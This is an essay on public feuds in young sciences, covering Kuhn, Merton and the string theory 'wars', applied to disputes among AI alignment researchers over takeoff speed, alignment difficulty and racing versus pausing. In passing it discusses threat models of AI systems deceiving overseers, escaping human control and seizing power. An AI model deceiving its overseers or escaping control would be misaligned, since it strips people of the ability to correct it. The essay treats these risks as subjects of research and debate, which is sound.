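# Public feuds in young sciences and what they say about disputes among AI safety researchers

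## What a scientific feud is, and how a healthy one differs from an entrenched one

A scientific feud is a public dispute in which researchers attack each other's competence or motives as well as each other's claims. Physicists have feuded over string theory, a proposed unified account of matter and gravity. Macroeconomists have feuded over what causes recessions and what governments can do about them. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now have feuds too.

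A legislator might hear one prominent researcher call the danger from AI manageable, and another reply that the first has not understood the problem. She probably cannot judge the technical argument, but she has to decide what to infer from the quarrel. The researchers may be having the ordinary disagreements of people working on a hard question, or they may have split into groups that no longer learn from each other. If they have split, she should give less weight to how confident any one group is.

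AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines with general abilities equal to or beyond those of humans might threaten human survival. After their work, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated the concern as five technical problems: a system may cause damage while pursuing its goal, earn a high score without doing the task, act in ways its supervisors have no time to check, try dangerous actions while it learns, or fail when conditions differ from those of its training. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

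A controversy is a sustained disagreement among researchers that each side thinks evidence or argument could settle. It becomes a feud when the opponents conduct it in public and also attack each other's competence or motives. The difference can be subtle. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses the recent research of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, as "galaxy-brained math proofs", and in the next sentence professes respect for him. This is harsh criticism of a research programme, but it is still controversy. It would have become part of a feud if the post had attributed his choice of method to vanity or to his funders.

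A camp is a group whose members share a position and cite, hire, fund or work with each other more than they do their opponents. A schism is a split after which two camps no longer share institutions or standards of evidence. Closure is the end of a controversy, whether because evidence or authority settles it or because people stop arguing.

"Young" needs a definition too, since string theory and macroeconomics are decades old. A young field is one without agreed methods or tests, whatever its age in years, and the description fits a specialty better than a whole discipline. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, looked for consensus in the titles and abstracts of about 168,000 articles from eight disciplines. Their index is 1 − H/H_max. H is the Shannon entropy of a discipline's word frequencies, a measure of how evenly its authors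 spread their language over the vocabulary, and H_max is the value H would take if every word were equally common. The more the authors concentrate on a few shared terms, the higher the index. Physics came out on top, and economics came out ahead of the other social sciences. On a companion measure, the stability of the core vocabulary over time, economics even beat biology. Neither discipline looks young by this yardstick, so whatever is young about string theory or macroeconomics sits below the level that the yardstick measures. (It is also a yardstick for words. Two economists can use "inflation" equally often and disagree completely about its cause.)

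### Fields before a shared paradigm

The best-known account of such fields is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn mainly uses "paradigm" to mean a past achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Researchers who accept a paradigm adopt its theory, its methods and its standards for a good solution.

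The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes what comes before normal science. Until Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. Some took light for particles given off by objects, some for a change in the medium between object and eye, and others thought that something issued from the eye itself. Each school emphasised the phenomena it explained best, and made special adjustments to explain the rest or left them for later. Since no author could assume a shared starting point, each rebuilt the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the schools. Kuhn counts their members as scientists, but judges their joint output to be "something less than science".

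His fuller example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, and regarded repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. Because they thought of electricity as a fluid, several members of the third group tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win the field over to his theory, even though the theory never quite accounted for how two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

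In Kuhn's account, an achievement ends the quarrel, and progress then speeds up because researchers can stop arguing over fundamentals. The sociologist Randall Collins, as summarised by Evans and colleagues, proposed a different order of events. In his account, new instruments let researchers find new phenomena, and because colleagues reward these discoveries and give little credit for contesting old results, people drift away from the old arguments. Agreement and rapid discovery then reinforce each other. Someone looking for signs that a feud will end should therefore look for a result that all the rival schools admire if Kuhn is right, or for enough new findings to make the feud a poor use of time if Collins is.

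Some alignment researchers call their own field pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says this means that researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods for making progress. The page also says they agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. If so, alignment is ahead of pre-Newtonian optics, where the schools did not agree on what needed explaining.

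The agreement may not go so deep. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three ideals that the word "alignment" can refer to. The first is that a system reliably does what its users or developers want. The second is that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as the spread of misinformation. The third is that a very capable future system doesn't pursue goals of its own against human interests and escape human control. These ideals can conflict in practice. Training a language model to state fewer falsehoods serves the first two, but a researcher who fears takeover may object to it because, without specific countermeasures, it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Researchers who hold different ideals can therefore agree on every fact about an experiment and still quarrel over whether its result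 is progress on alignment.

The prefix "pre-" also implies that a paradigm will come. But Kuhn drew his examples from sciences that did eventually reach consensus, and he left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. He thought that conferences and institutes usually arrive with a first paradigm in the natural sciences, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. Alignment largely does too, so an outsider can't infer its maturity from its conferences and institutes.

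### Two readings of a feud

On one reading, feuds are a sign of health. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a false opinion is worth hearing, since people understand a true one better after seeing it defended. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the objectivity of science comes from mutual criticism rather than from the fairness of individual scientists. He also saw a use for stubbornness, because if researchers drop a theory at the first objection, nobody finds out how much it could have explained. David Hull, a philosopher who studied feuding biologists, made a related argument in *Science as a Process* (1988) that rivals have strong reason to look for errors that friends would let pass. The Leyden jar fits this reading well, since it came from partisans who stuck with the fluid theory despite its known failures.

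*The political anatomy of controversy in the sciences* (1987) opens with a sociologist's claim that disagreements are "the very lifeblood of science", and presents it as a break with older views. The philosopher Norman Campbell, for example, had defined science by the areas where people could reach agreement.

The darker reading draws on the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) set out what he took to be the moral rules of research. One of them, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, religion or personal qualities of the person who makes it. "Ethnocentrism is not compatible with universalism," he wrote, and his example was the First World War. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck, signed a manifesto, and in the polemic that followed, normally dispassionate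 researchers accused "enemy" colleagues of dishonesty and incompetence. Applying Merton's worry about nations to camps within one science goes slightly beyond his example, but members of a camp also have colleagues to please and a side to be loyal to. Publicity adds to the problem, because before an audience a researcher loses standing by conceding a point and finds it easier to answer a caricature of the opponent than the opponent's actual argument.

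He did not condemn every quarrel, and he thought disputes over who discovered something first were a normal result of a system that rewards scientists with recognition. He also noticed that scientists who accused colleagues of national bias during the war were upholding the rule against bias even while they broke it, because the accusation assumes that bias is wrong. An outsider will therefore learn little from counting insults, since researchers can call each other biased while sharing a standard of evidence, or stay polite after giving up on each other.

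Listening to the disputants can also mislead an outsider. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) drew on their own studies of live disputes. They grant that controversies reveal much that laboratories normally hide, but say they can give an unrealistic picture of everyday research. Brian Martin wrote to 51 people in 11 countries about the fluoridation of drinking water, and 36 replied. Supporters and opponents answered at similar rates, but only opponents sent him articles, contacts and comments, and he knew this would affect what he wrote. Pam Scott studied a dispute over importing live foot-and-mouth virus into an Australian laboratory. She tried to stay neutral, but both sides decided that her work favoured the laboratory's opponents. An outsider does better to look at things that leave a record no matter which side talks more.

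### Five signs

Five things help separate a healthy feud from an entrenched one: whether opponents cite and work with each other, whether anyone revises their views, whether both sides agree on what evidence would count, whether jobs and money depend on which side people take, and whether the disputed question narrows over time.

Citations and joint work show whether arguments reach the other camp. Most eighteenth-century electricians read one another's books, yet their theories had no more than a family resemblance, so reading an opponent's work is a weak sign by itself. A citation may also be hostile. Joint work is better evidence, because opponents who write together have to agree on at least a few sentences. Kuhn and Popper did not write together, but after they argued at a colloquium in the 1960s, one volume collected the papers from both sides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's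 *Thomas Kuhn* recounts.

The most direct sign that evidence has some force in a feud is that people change their minds, but an observer has to consider more than the leaders. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, never accepted Franklin's theory, and by Franklin's account "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", except for one pupil. The study of electricity moved on without him because others converted and newcomers chose the better theory, so one famous holdout is little proof that a feud is entrenched. A feud looks entrenched when the younger members of each camp hold exactly what their teachers held. Unanimity can also mislead, because, as Kuhn observed, a profession that has adopted a paradigm ignores the people who refuse it.

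Two sides agree about evidence when each can say in advance what result would count against it. Kuhn wrote that schools that disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution "talk through each other", and that each theory passes the tests its own supporters set but fails some of its opponents'. Agreement can be as modest as accepting that no experiment could tell two theories apart. Electricians soon reached that conclusion after Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that electricity consists of two fluids instead of one, and both sides went on using Franklin's results. People in alignment are still asking what counts as evidence in their field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on Nora Ammann's essays about that question and about how to measure progress, and proposes rules such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they run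 a study.

Jobs and money matter because a person who would lose her job by changing her mind has a reason not to change it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic, Dai, who holds that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". An outsider should check whether a researcher's job or funding depends on her position, and give little weight to the accusation alone, since anyone can make it. In the Australian virus dispute, the laboratory's supporters said that its scientific critics feared for their own research budgets, and the critics responded with an accusation of empire-building. A claim can be true even if the person making it has a stake in it, but the stake makes a refusal to revise harder to interpret, because conviction and self-preservation look the same from outside.

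A narrowing disagreement is the slowest sign of a healthy feud to appear, and perhaps the hardest to fake. Before Franklin, electricians disagreed about which phenomena were electrical; a generation later they were arguing over whether there was one electrical fluid or two. An entrenched feud tends to widen, moving from a particular result to the standards for judging results and then to the character of the people involved. A disagreement can also narrow because one side has left the field or lost its funding, so narrowing is stronger evidence of a healthy feud when the people who gave ground are still there and can say what persuaded them.

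## The public record of disputes among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have many of their disputes on public forums, mainly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They answer each other in comments that stay online for years, so outsiders can look up who replied to whom, in what tone, and whether anyone changed their mind.

### Takeoff speed

The oldest of these disputes is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the debate at the time, recounts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions build on each other over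 decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself would very quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world. People now dispute how quickly he meant. A former MIRI employee understood him to mean that AI might go from being almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months, and wishes that everyone had made more precise predictions.

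In 2018, Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be slower. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, compares him with Hanson in *What just happened?* (2026). Christiano was more willing than Hanson to accept that general machine intelligence would be enormously important, and disputed only the path to it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since the world economy takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19% and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one, which people will use profitably. He concluded that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner if takeoff were slow.

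Yudkowsky disliked that last claim. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on the 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce the commentary and the conversation that followed. He called the phrasing "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Christiano had been counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so the two statements were compatible. Yudkowsky also kept saying that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano's replies in the comments grew sharp enough that a reader joked about them on another forum.

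The two sides also did not agree on how to use evidence. World output showed no sign of the acceleration that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. By one commenter's account, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster of AI progress, mostly took this as a reason to think that general AI was more than ten years away, while the commenter mostly took it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Both inferences are reasonable, because if general AI arrives soon without prior acceleration, the takeoff can hardly be slow in Christiano's sense, so a person has to give up either the early date or the slow takeoff. The commenter also complained, about their own writing as well as others', of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's historical analogy with one of its own, and of too little modelling of the mechanisms involved.

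By 2026 Ngo thought events had vindicated Christiano's arguments for "a much slower takeoff than Eliezer originally predicted". This seems right if the original forecast was a takeoff of days to months, since language models have been useful for intellectual work for years without overpowering anyone.

Ngo declares Christiano vindicated about the past, but that doesn't mean that Christiano has won the argument. As one sceptic pointed out, world output has not yet doubled within four years, so by Christiano's definition the takeoff has yet to begin. (Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of real US growth in the first nine months of 2025, but the economy is growing by only a few per cent a year, and doubling in four years takes about 19%.) A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, which reviews how Yudkowsky's arguments have aged, puts Christiano ahead on predictions but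 says that the gap "isn't huge" and recalls a bet Christiano lost over the Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter had spoken to Christiano a few days earlier, and reports that he now gives only a 40% chance to a takeoff that is slow by his own definition. In 2018 he had called it significantly more likely than a fast one. If the report is accurate, Christiano has moved towards Yudkowsky's view of what is to come.

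Ngo records no matching concession from Yudkowsky. One commenter wrote in 2025 that AI had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad without much effect on the economy, and that this should surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky. The former MIRI employee reread part of the 2021 conversation and found Christiano slightly ahead, because he had predicted more investment and revenue. The disagreement has narrowed, since few people now defend a jump from useless to all-powerful within weeks. The remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI can do most AI research, and neither man's forecast about that has been tested yet.

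### How hard alignment is

A slow takeoff would give alignment researchers more chances to learn from mistakes, but Yudkowsky doubts that those chances would be enough. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect failure. The central one is that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a mistake with a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. He also doubted that good behaviour during safe training would carry over to dangerous situations, that researchers could read a system's internal workings well enough to catch a hostile one, and that they could rely on one AI to check another. He argued that whoever first aligned a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. One reader called the list a long, angry post about how nobody else could do original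 work.

Christiano answered Yudkowsky point by point. He began with points of agreement, including that powerful AI systems could well take control from humanity permanently. His main objection to the argument about the "first critical try" was that it downplays what researchers can learn from tries that aren't critical. For example, systems will probably attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some warning. He thought Yudkowsky went from "this approach doesn't obviously solve the problem" to "this approach is doomed". He also argued that stories of catastrophe tend to feature an AI much smarter than it needs to be to cause one. He expected the first dangerous system to be only just capable enough, and thought that by the time a much smarter one exists, people may already have aligned systems nearly as capable to help them. He added that because any one of many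 approaches might work, a pessimist has to show that all of them fail.

This exchange was much better than the one over takeoff. Christiano addressed Yudkowsky's arguments and didn't attack him personally. The list changed at least one mind, though not in the direction Yudkowsky intended. A researcher told him that it had made alignment look easier. The researcher had expected a gloomy post and was relieved to find no new obstacle in it.

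Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, wrote a long rebuttal in 2023 after Yudkowsky argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope began with Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so their objections stay general. Pope considered himself an insider and wanted to object to particular arguments, including one about evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception, and Yudkowsky concluded that optimising a mind for a goal does not make it want that goal. Pope replied that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. He argued that a language model's training data, by contrast, contains human values throughout, and developers can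 reward the model for acting on them.

Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about what would follow if Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky expected that alignment would then be even harder than he thought, since new engineering projects are rarely easier than people expect. Pope said that someone who is wrong about a problem he considers nearly hopeless should expect it to be easier than he thought. The disagreement matters because a forecaster who expects all his mistakes to be on the optimistic side has little reason to worry less when a system behaves better than he predicted.

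Yudkowsky first asked Pope which part of the rebuttal he thought strongest, since the whole was too long to answer, and why he had replied to a podcast when fuller written arguments existed. A reader who summarised the rebuttal for non-specialists ended with a better question, which was why Yudkowsky treats progress in present systems as a sign that the danger is near if he fears an AI very unlike them. Pope thinks that present methods can lead to general AI, and that what researchers learn about aligning today's systems will therefore still apply. Whether he is right is probably the crux of the whole dispute, meaning the question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the main issue.

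Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Several people who also work on the risks of AI reviewed it critically. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, found the book disappointing. He objected to its use of the evolution analogy and to what he saw as an unstated assumption that AI progress would jump. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, recommended the first two parts to lay readers, although the book had not persuaded him of its thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the gradualists in the book by arguing that however many weak systems people have practised on, there will be a first system that could take over, and what worked on the weak ones may fail on that one. Pope had raised MacAskill's first objection in 2023 and Christiano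 had raised the second in 2018, so the argument over how difficult alignment is had reached a larger audience without narrowing much.

### Race or stop

The book also calls on governments to halt work on superintelligence, and the disagreement over this is institutional as well as intellectual. In 2023 a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky's sympathisers could sign it along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who were building the systems in question. A second statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The physicist Max Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

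In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark sees two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of market competition, China or the lack of regulation, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because it might be uncontrollable, cause extinction or concentrate power. Tegmark says Camp A also tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts approve them. He admits that a person's employer is an imperfect guide to their camp. Someone at a leading company told him he would sign if it weren't for the effect on his career, and Tegmark offered to let employees sign on the condition that a certain number of their colleagues did too.

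The first objection in the comments was that Tegmark was helping to create the split he described. The commenter thought the distinction roughly right, but worried that naming two groups would harden the division between them and that a title asking readers which side they were on encouraged polarisation. Another commenter defended the sharp line because it broke up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. This commenter thought persuasion and even shaming are sometimes necessary when lives are at stake. Both could be right, since a name can describe a real difference and still make it harder for people to change sides later.

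Some people had already changed sides. One commenter used to think that the good side should build superintelligence before somebody evil did, but dropped that view after realising how hard alignment is. Another, who had signed in 2023, would not sign the 2025 statement. This person liked its first condition, about safety, and would gladly have signed a statement containing only that, but rejected the demand for public support because the public had opposed many things that turned out well, such as seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine.

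An OpenAI employee gave different reasons for not signing. The employee wrote that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence or a way to separate work on it from work on AI in general, and that a prohibition would push companies or countries to develop it in secret, which would be terrible for safety. The employee also urged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and expected no harm to come to them. Someone replied that these colleagues might fear a future management more than the present one. Tegmark had already defended the vagueness, arguing that legislators work out definitions after the public agrees it wants a ban. One supporter added that the statement never mentions law, and that biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1975 without a law requiring it.

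The quarrel over a third group was less friendly. A commenter proposed this group, C, for people who are deeply uncertain whether anyone can align superintelligence in a race, or stop the race, and who therefore want both efforts to have enough resources. A critic replied, "C is fake, it's part of A, and A is fake." The critic explained that stated positions on this subject are so often insincere that it makes more sense to classify people by what they do, and guessed that almost nobody who claims the third position deserves funding for it. Another participant objected that calling a view fake implies that nobody holds it. The critic conceded some uncertainty but stood by the word. The controversy had become a feud, because the participants were now arguing about whether people who professed the third position were lying, rather than whether the position was correct.

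Tegmark drew his line between the camps before Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and before Amodei published an essay on the same theme that September. The letter and the essay blur that line less than they might appear to, because a company can want the whole industry to slow down and still intend to build superintelligence, and it can endorse a letter without accepting a binding rule. But they weaken the part of Camp A's case that rests on inevitability, since there is little point in asking people to slow down something that nobody can slow down.

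Individual employees further blur the line between Tegmark's camps. Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that may come to know more than they do. Commenting on *What just happened?*, he said that speeding up one's preferred AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. One of his favourite proposals for coordinating a slowdown would require companies to devote substantial computing power to research that they publish. Marks has no obvious place in Tegmark's scheme, because he works at a Camp A company but rejects Camp A's main reason for racing.

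### A complaint of too little dispute

Ngo thinks that alignment researchers have quarrelled too little. He made this complaint in response to the charge that they had helped speed up AI development. In *What just happened?* he blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and strong norms of charity, which led members of the community to treat opponents as mistaken and hardly ever as dishonest. As a result, he says, they never established publicly who was rationalizing or lying. He includes himself in this criticism. While preparing the essay, he found that he had once downvoted a post critical of OpenAI, and he thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate the company.

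Ngo's complaint is about a lack of criticism of executives and employers. He searched for critical statements about OpenAI from Christiano's years there and found none, only an endorsement of its safety team, and he adds that he did no better himself when he worked at the company. Alignment researchers do dismiss each other's work freely. In 2024 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote that almost all of it was worthless. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised objected to being drawn into an "alignment culture war". In the comments, one participant said that most people in the field do not understand the main obstacles to alignment. When the organiser answered that they understood them very well, the reply was "I don't believe you." These attacks were on research programmes and on other researchers' understanding, and they had few consequences for the people who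 made them.

Marks defended his silence on such matters as a policy. He thinks people are too easily drawn into social disputes and overrate their importance, so he comments publicly on technical questions he knows about and doesn't denounce or cheer for groups. He wants readers to be able to take his words at face value. He told Ngo he agreed that his policy was much the same as Christiano's had been, and that he ought to drop it if it had made things worse, but he wanted a careful estimate of whether it had.

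Ngo declined to provide an estimate, because it would depend on what would have happened otherwise, which he thinks nobody can judge reliably, and because he cares more about how far people have been rationalising. He then proposed to another critic a norm that the community should treat an argument that relies on such hypotheticals as a rationalisation unless its author has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising a boss. The critic answered that this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The critic has a point. Ngo's rule goes against Merton's universalism, since it would have people consider the person before the claim. But when nobody can check the argument, the person's record may be the only thing people can check.

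Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thought most people could not keep up the standard Ngo was asking for. In early 2023 his group discussed several ideas that might have made AI more capable, but did not publish them. It got almost no credit for its restraint, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo's example of someone praised for integrity was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that somebody with even better judgement might never have joined, and then few people would have listened to them. Over time, he said, rewards change what people sincerely believe, and being intelligent just helps them find cleverer justifications. Ngo accepted much of this, but replied that he hoped to influence a few leaders and didn't mind if the group that met his standard stayed small.

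A former member of DeepMind's communications staff agreed with Ngo about the fear but gave a different cause. The staffer wrote that from 2018 the company encouraged researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and change the subject to health or climate. Relaxing the rule took months of internal argument. The resistance had come from middle managers who knew too little about the subject, not from orders at the top. So some of the silence that Ngo attributes to the community's manners came from an ordinary press policy.

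One commenter thought motivated reasoning explained less than Ngo believed, because the parties disagree so deeply on substance. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment work will worry less about making them more capable, and so will someone who cares more about how good the future is than about slightly better odds of survival. Either could reach conclusions that Ngo finds suspicious without being biased. Another commenter remarked that Ngo's contrarian essays had brought him plenty of approval, so he too might be following incentives.

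Readers persuaded Ngo to revise some of his claims. The essay had faulted Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size. After commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, Ngo retracted the claim in the text. He had also treated early work on training models with human feedback as a predictable mistake. When a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised some of it at the time, Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet. Marks wrote out Ngo's position in his own words to check that he understood it. Ngo said Marks had caught one part but not the main one, and they arranged to talk in person. This much give and take is unexpected around an essay that accuses much of a field of self-deception, and it counts against the idea that the field has already split beyond repair.

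### Who the documents leave out

All of these people chose to write in public, and most of them already had a reputation. We know about some of the colleagues who stayed silent only by accident. When Christiano replied to the 2022 list, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment commented that they had privately written a very similar set of disagreements. "Why privately?!" asked Yudkowsky, who wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Several commenters told him that his own condescension was the reason. The student first cited the work of turning notes into a proper post, then the fear of looking like a conceited newcomer, and finally the expectation that someone better known would do the job better. A person who counted the objections published that week would have missed this one, and might have missed many more like it.

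Disputes inside companies leave even fewer traces. A researcher who worked at OpenAI in the years Ngo describes says they argued at the time against one of the projects Ngo criticises, telling everyone involved that its safety rationale was obviously wrong. The public learned of this in 2026, from a comment under someone else's essay. According to Ngo, Christiano also opposed one of OpenAI's decisions to build larger models internally rather than in public. The absence of a public quarrel is therefore poor evidence that people agreed.

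Prominent writers may also disagree more than their readers do. After Tegmark's post, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum concluded with dismay that most of the movement belonged to Camp A. In a poll another member had run there, 13% of the 39 voters wanted nobody ever to build general AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, and only 5% wanted to speed up. The first member replied that what counts is money, power and influence, and that the voters included no large donors and nobody from the movement's main organisations. The objection is fair, and 39 volunteers are too few to represent a movement. But the first member was asking who holds the power, while the second was asking what most people think. Essays and comment threads are good evidence of what particular people argued and when they conceded, but an outsider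 can't learn from them how many others agree or whether those others have sorted themselves into camps.

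## Case study of the string theory dispute

The feud over string theory began about twenty years before Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff, so outsiders have had longer to see how it turned out.

### The theory, and why nobody can test it directly

Physicists have two excellent theories that do not fit together. General relativity, Einstein's account of gravity, works for planets and galaxies. The standard model, which rests on quantum theory, works for elementary particles and the three other forces of nature. Gravity between particles is so weak that physicists can nearly always use one theory and ignore the other, but describing a black hole requires both.

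String theorists replace point-like particles with tiny strings, whose different vibrations would show up as different particles. The theory began as an attempt to describe the strong nuclear force, but its equations contained an unwanted extra particle. In 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk pointed out that this particle could be the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. Edward Witten, the most influential string theorist, therefore counts gravity as a prediction of the theory, although gravity was already known. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival, have the narrower aim of giving a quantum description of space itself, without the other forces.

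String theory is hard to test directly because strings would become visible only at extremely high energies. Ginsparg and Glashow (1986), in *Desperately Seeking Superstrings?*, put the energy needed at about 10^19 GeV (a unit of particle energy) and saw a gap of sixteen orders of magnitude between strings and anything observable. The Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, has since reached about 10^4 GeV, which is still too low by a factor of around 10^15.

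Physicists could also try to calculate from the theory what ordinary particles should be like. But the theory needs ten dimensions, and the six that nobody sees can curl up in a vast number of ways, each giving a universe with its own particles and forces. Physicists call this set of possibilities the landscape. A common estimate of its size is 10^500, and no one knows how to find the one that describes our universe.

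### From Glashow to the "string wars"

In September 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green showed that some inconsistencies that had threatened the theory cancel out in ten dimensions, and theorists rushed into the field. Less than two years later Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in the standard model, complained that years of work by dozens of the best physicists had produced no verifiable prediction. They granted that the theory might be right, and that in principle it fixed the properties of every particle with no adjustable numbers. But they thought that calculating the electron's mass from strings would be a trillion times harder than explaining human behaviour from atomic physics. They feared that the subject would end up in schools of divinity, with "faith replacing science once again".

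Some of the doubters were string theorists. Michael Duff gave a lecture in 1987 called "Not the standard superstring review", which he recalls in *Thirty years of Erice on the brane* (2018). He told his audience that he found superstrings the most exciting development in theoretical physics for many years, but he gave more weight to the unsolved problems than his colleagues did and expected contact with experiment to take longer. In 2002 Tom Banks gave a talk called *A Critique of Pure String Theory* at the field's annual conference.

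The general public heard little of this until 2006, when two critics published books. Peter Woit had trained as a particle theorist, declined to work on strings and moved to the mathematics department at Columbia University. He called his book *Not Even Wrong*, after the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult for ideas too vague to refute. Lee Smolin, who wrote *The Trouble with Physics*, had published on string theory but worked mainly on loop quantum gravity. *Contested Boundaries* (Ritson and Camilleri, 2015) reports that both men said they were partly responding to popular books and media reports that told a misleading story of progress and triumph.

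The argument spread to blogs, newspapers and public debates. In 2007 Smolin debated Duff and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Duff accused the critics of appealing to the public after losing the argument among scientists. Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate who has himself criticised string theory, also disliked the publicity, because it suggested that general arguments were enough to dismiss technical research.

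By then the participants in the dispute, which a journalist named the "string wars", were attacking each other's motives as well as each other's physics. Leonard Susskind, one of the theory's founders, asked whether the critics were "disgruntled conspiracy theorists, angry at being ignored". Some string theorists refused to debate Woit or Smolin, or anyone who had read their books. Bob Henderson reports in a Nautilus profile of Woit that a Harvard physicist compared Woit to a terrorist and publicly called for his death. Woit could be rude too, and later called the string theorist Joseph Polchinski "sleazy and unprofessional".

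### Whether an untestable theory is science

Glashow charged that a belief nobody can refute lies outside science. He and Ginsparg contrasted string theory with the simplest grand unified theories, which join the three forces other than gravity. Those theories also concern energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator, but they implied that protons decay. Experimenters looked for the decay, did not find it, and ruled the theories out. Woit made a broader charge in 2001, writing that string theory "makes no predictions whatsoever".

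't Hooft accepts most of the critics' facts but rejects their conclusion. Though he agrees that string theory has neither explained the known features of the standard model nor offered a definite test, he thinks such results are "still way out of reach for respectable theories of physics". If he is right, the critics are demanding something that no theory of quantum gravity can yet provide.

Carlo Rovelli helped found loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, so he had reason to press Glashow's charge, and he does so in *A critical look at strings* (2011). He lists effects that string theorists had suggested experimenters might see, including black holes at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, and says that observation has gone against all of them. The theory survived because it allowed these effects without requiring them. But Rovelli also writes that loop quantum gravity is "in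 no better shape either", and that the same condemnation applies to every other approach to quantum gravity.

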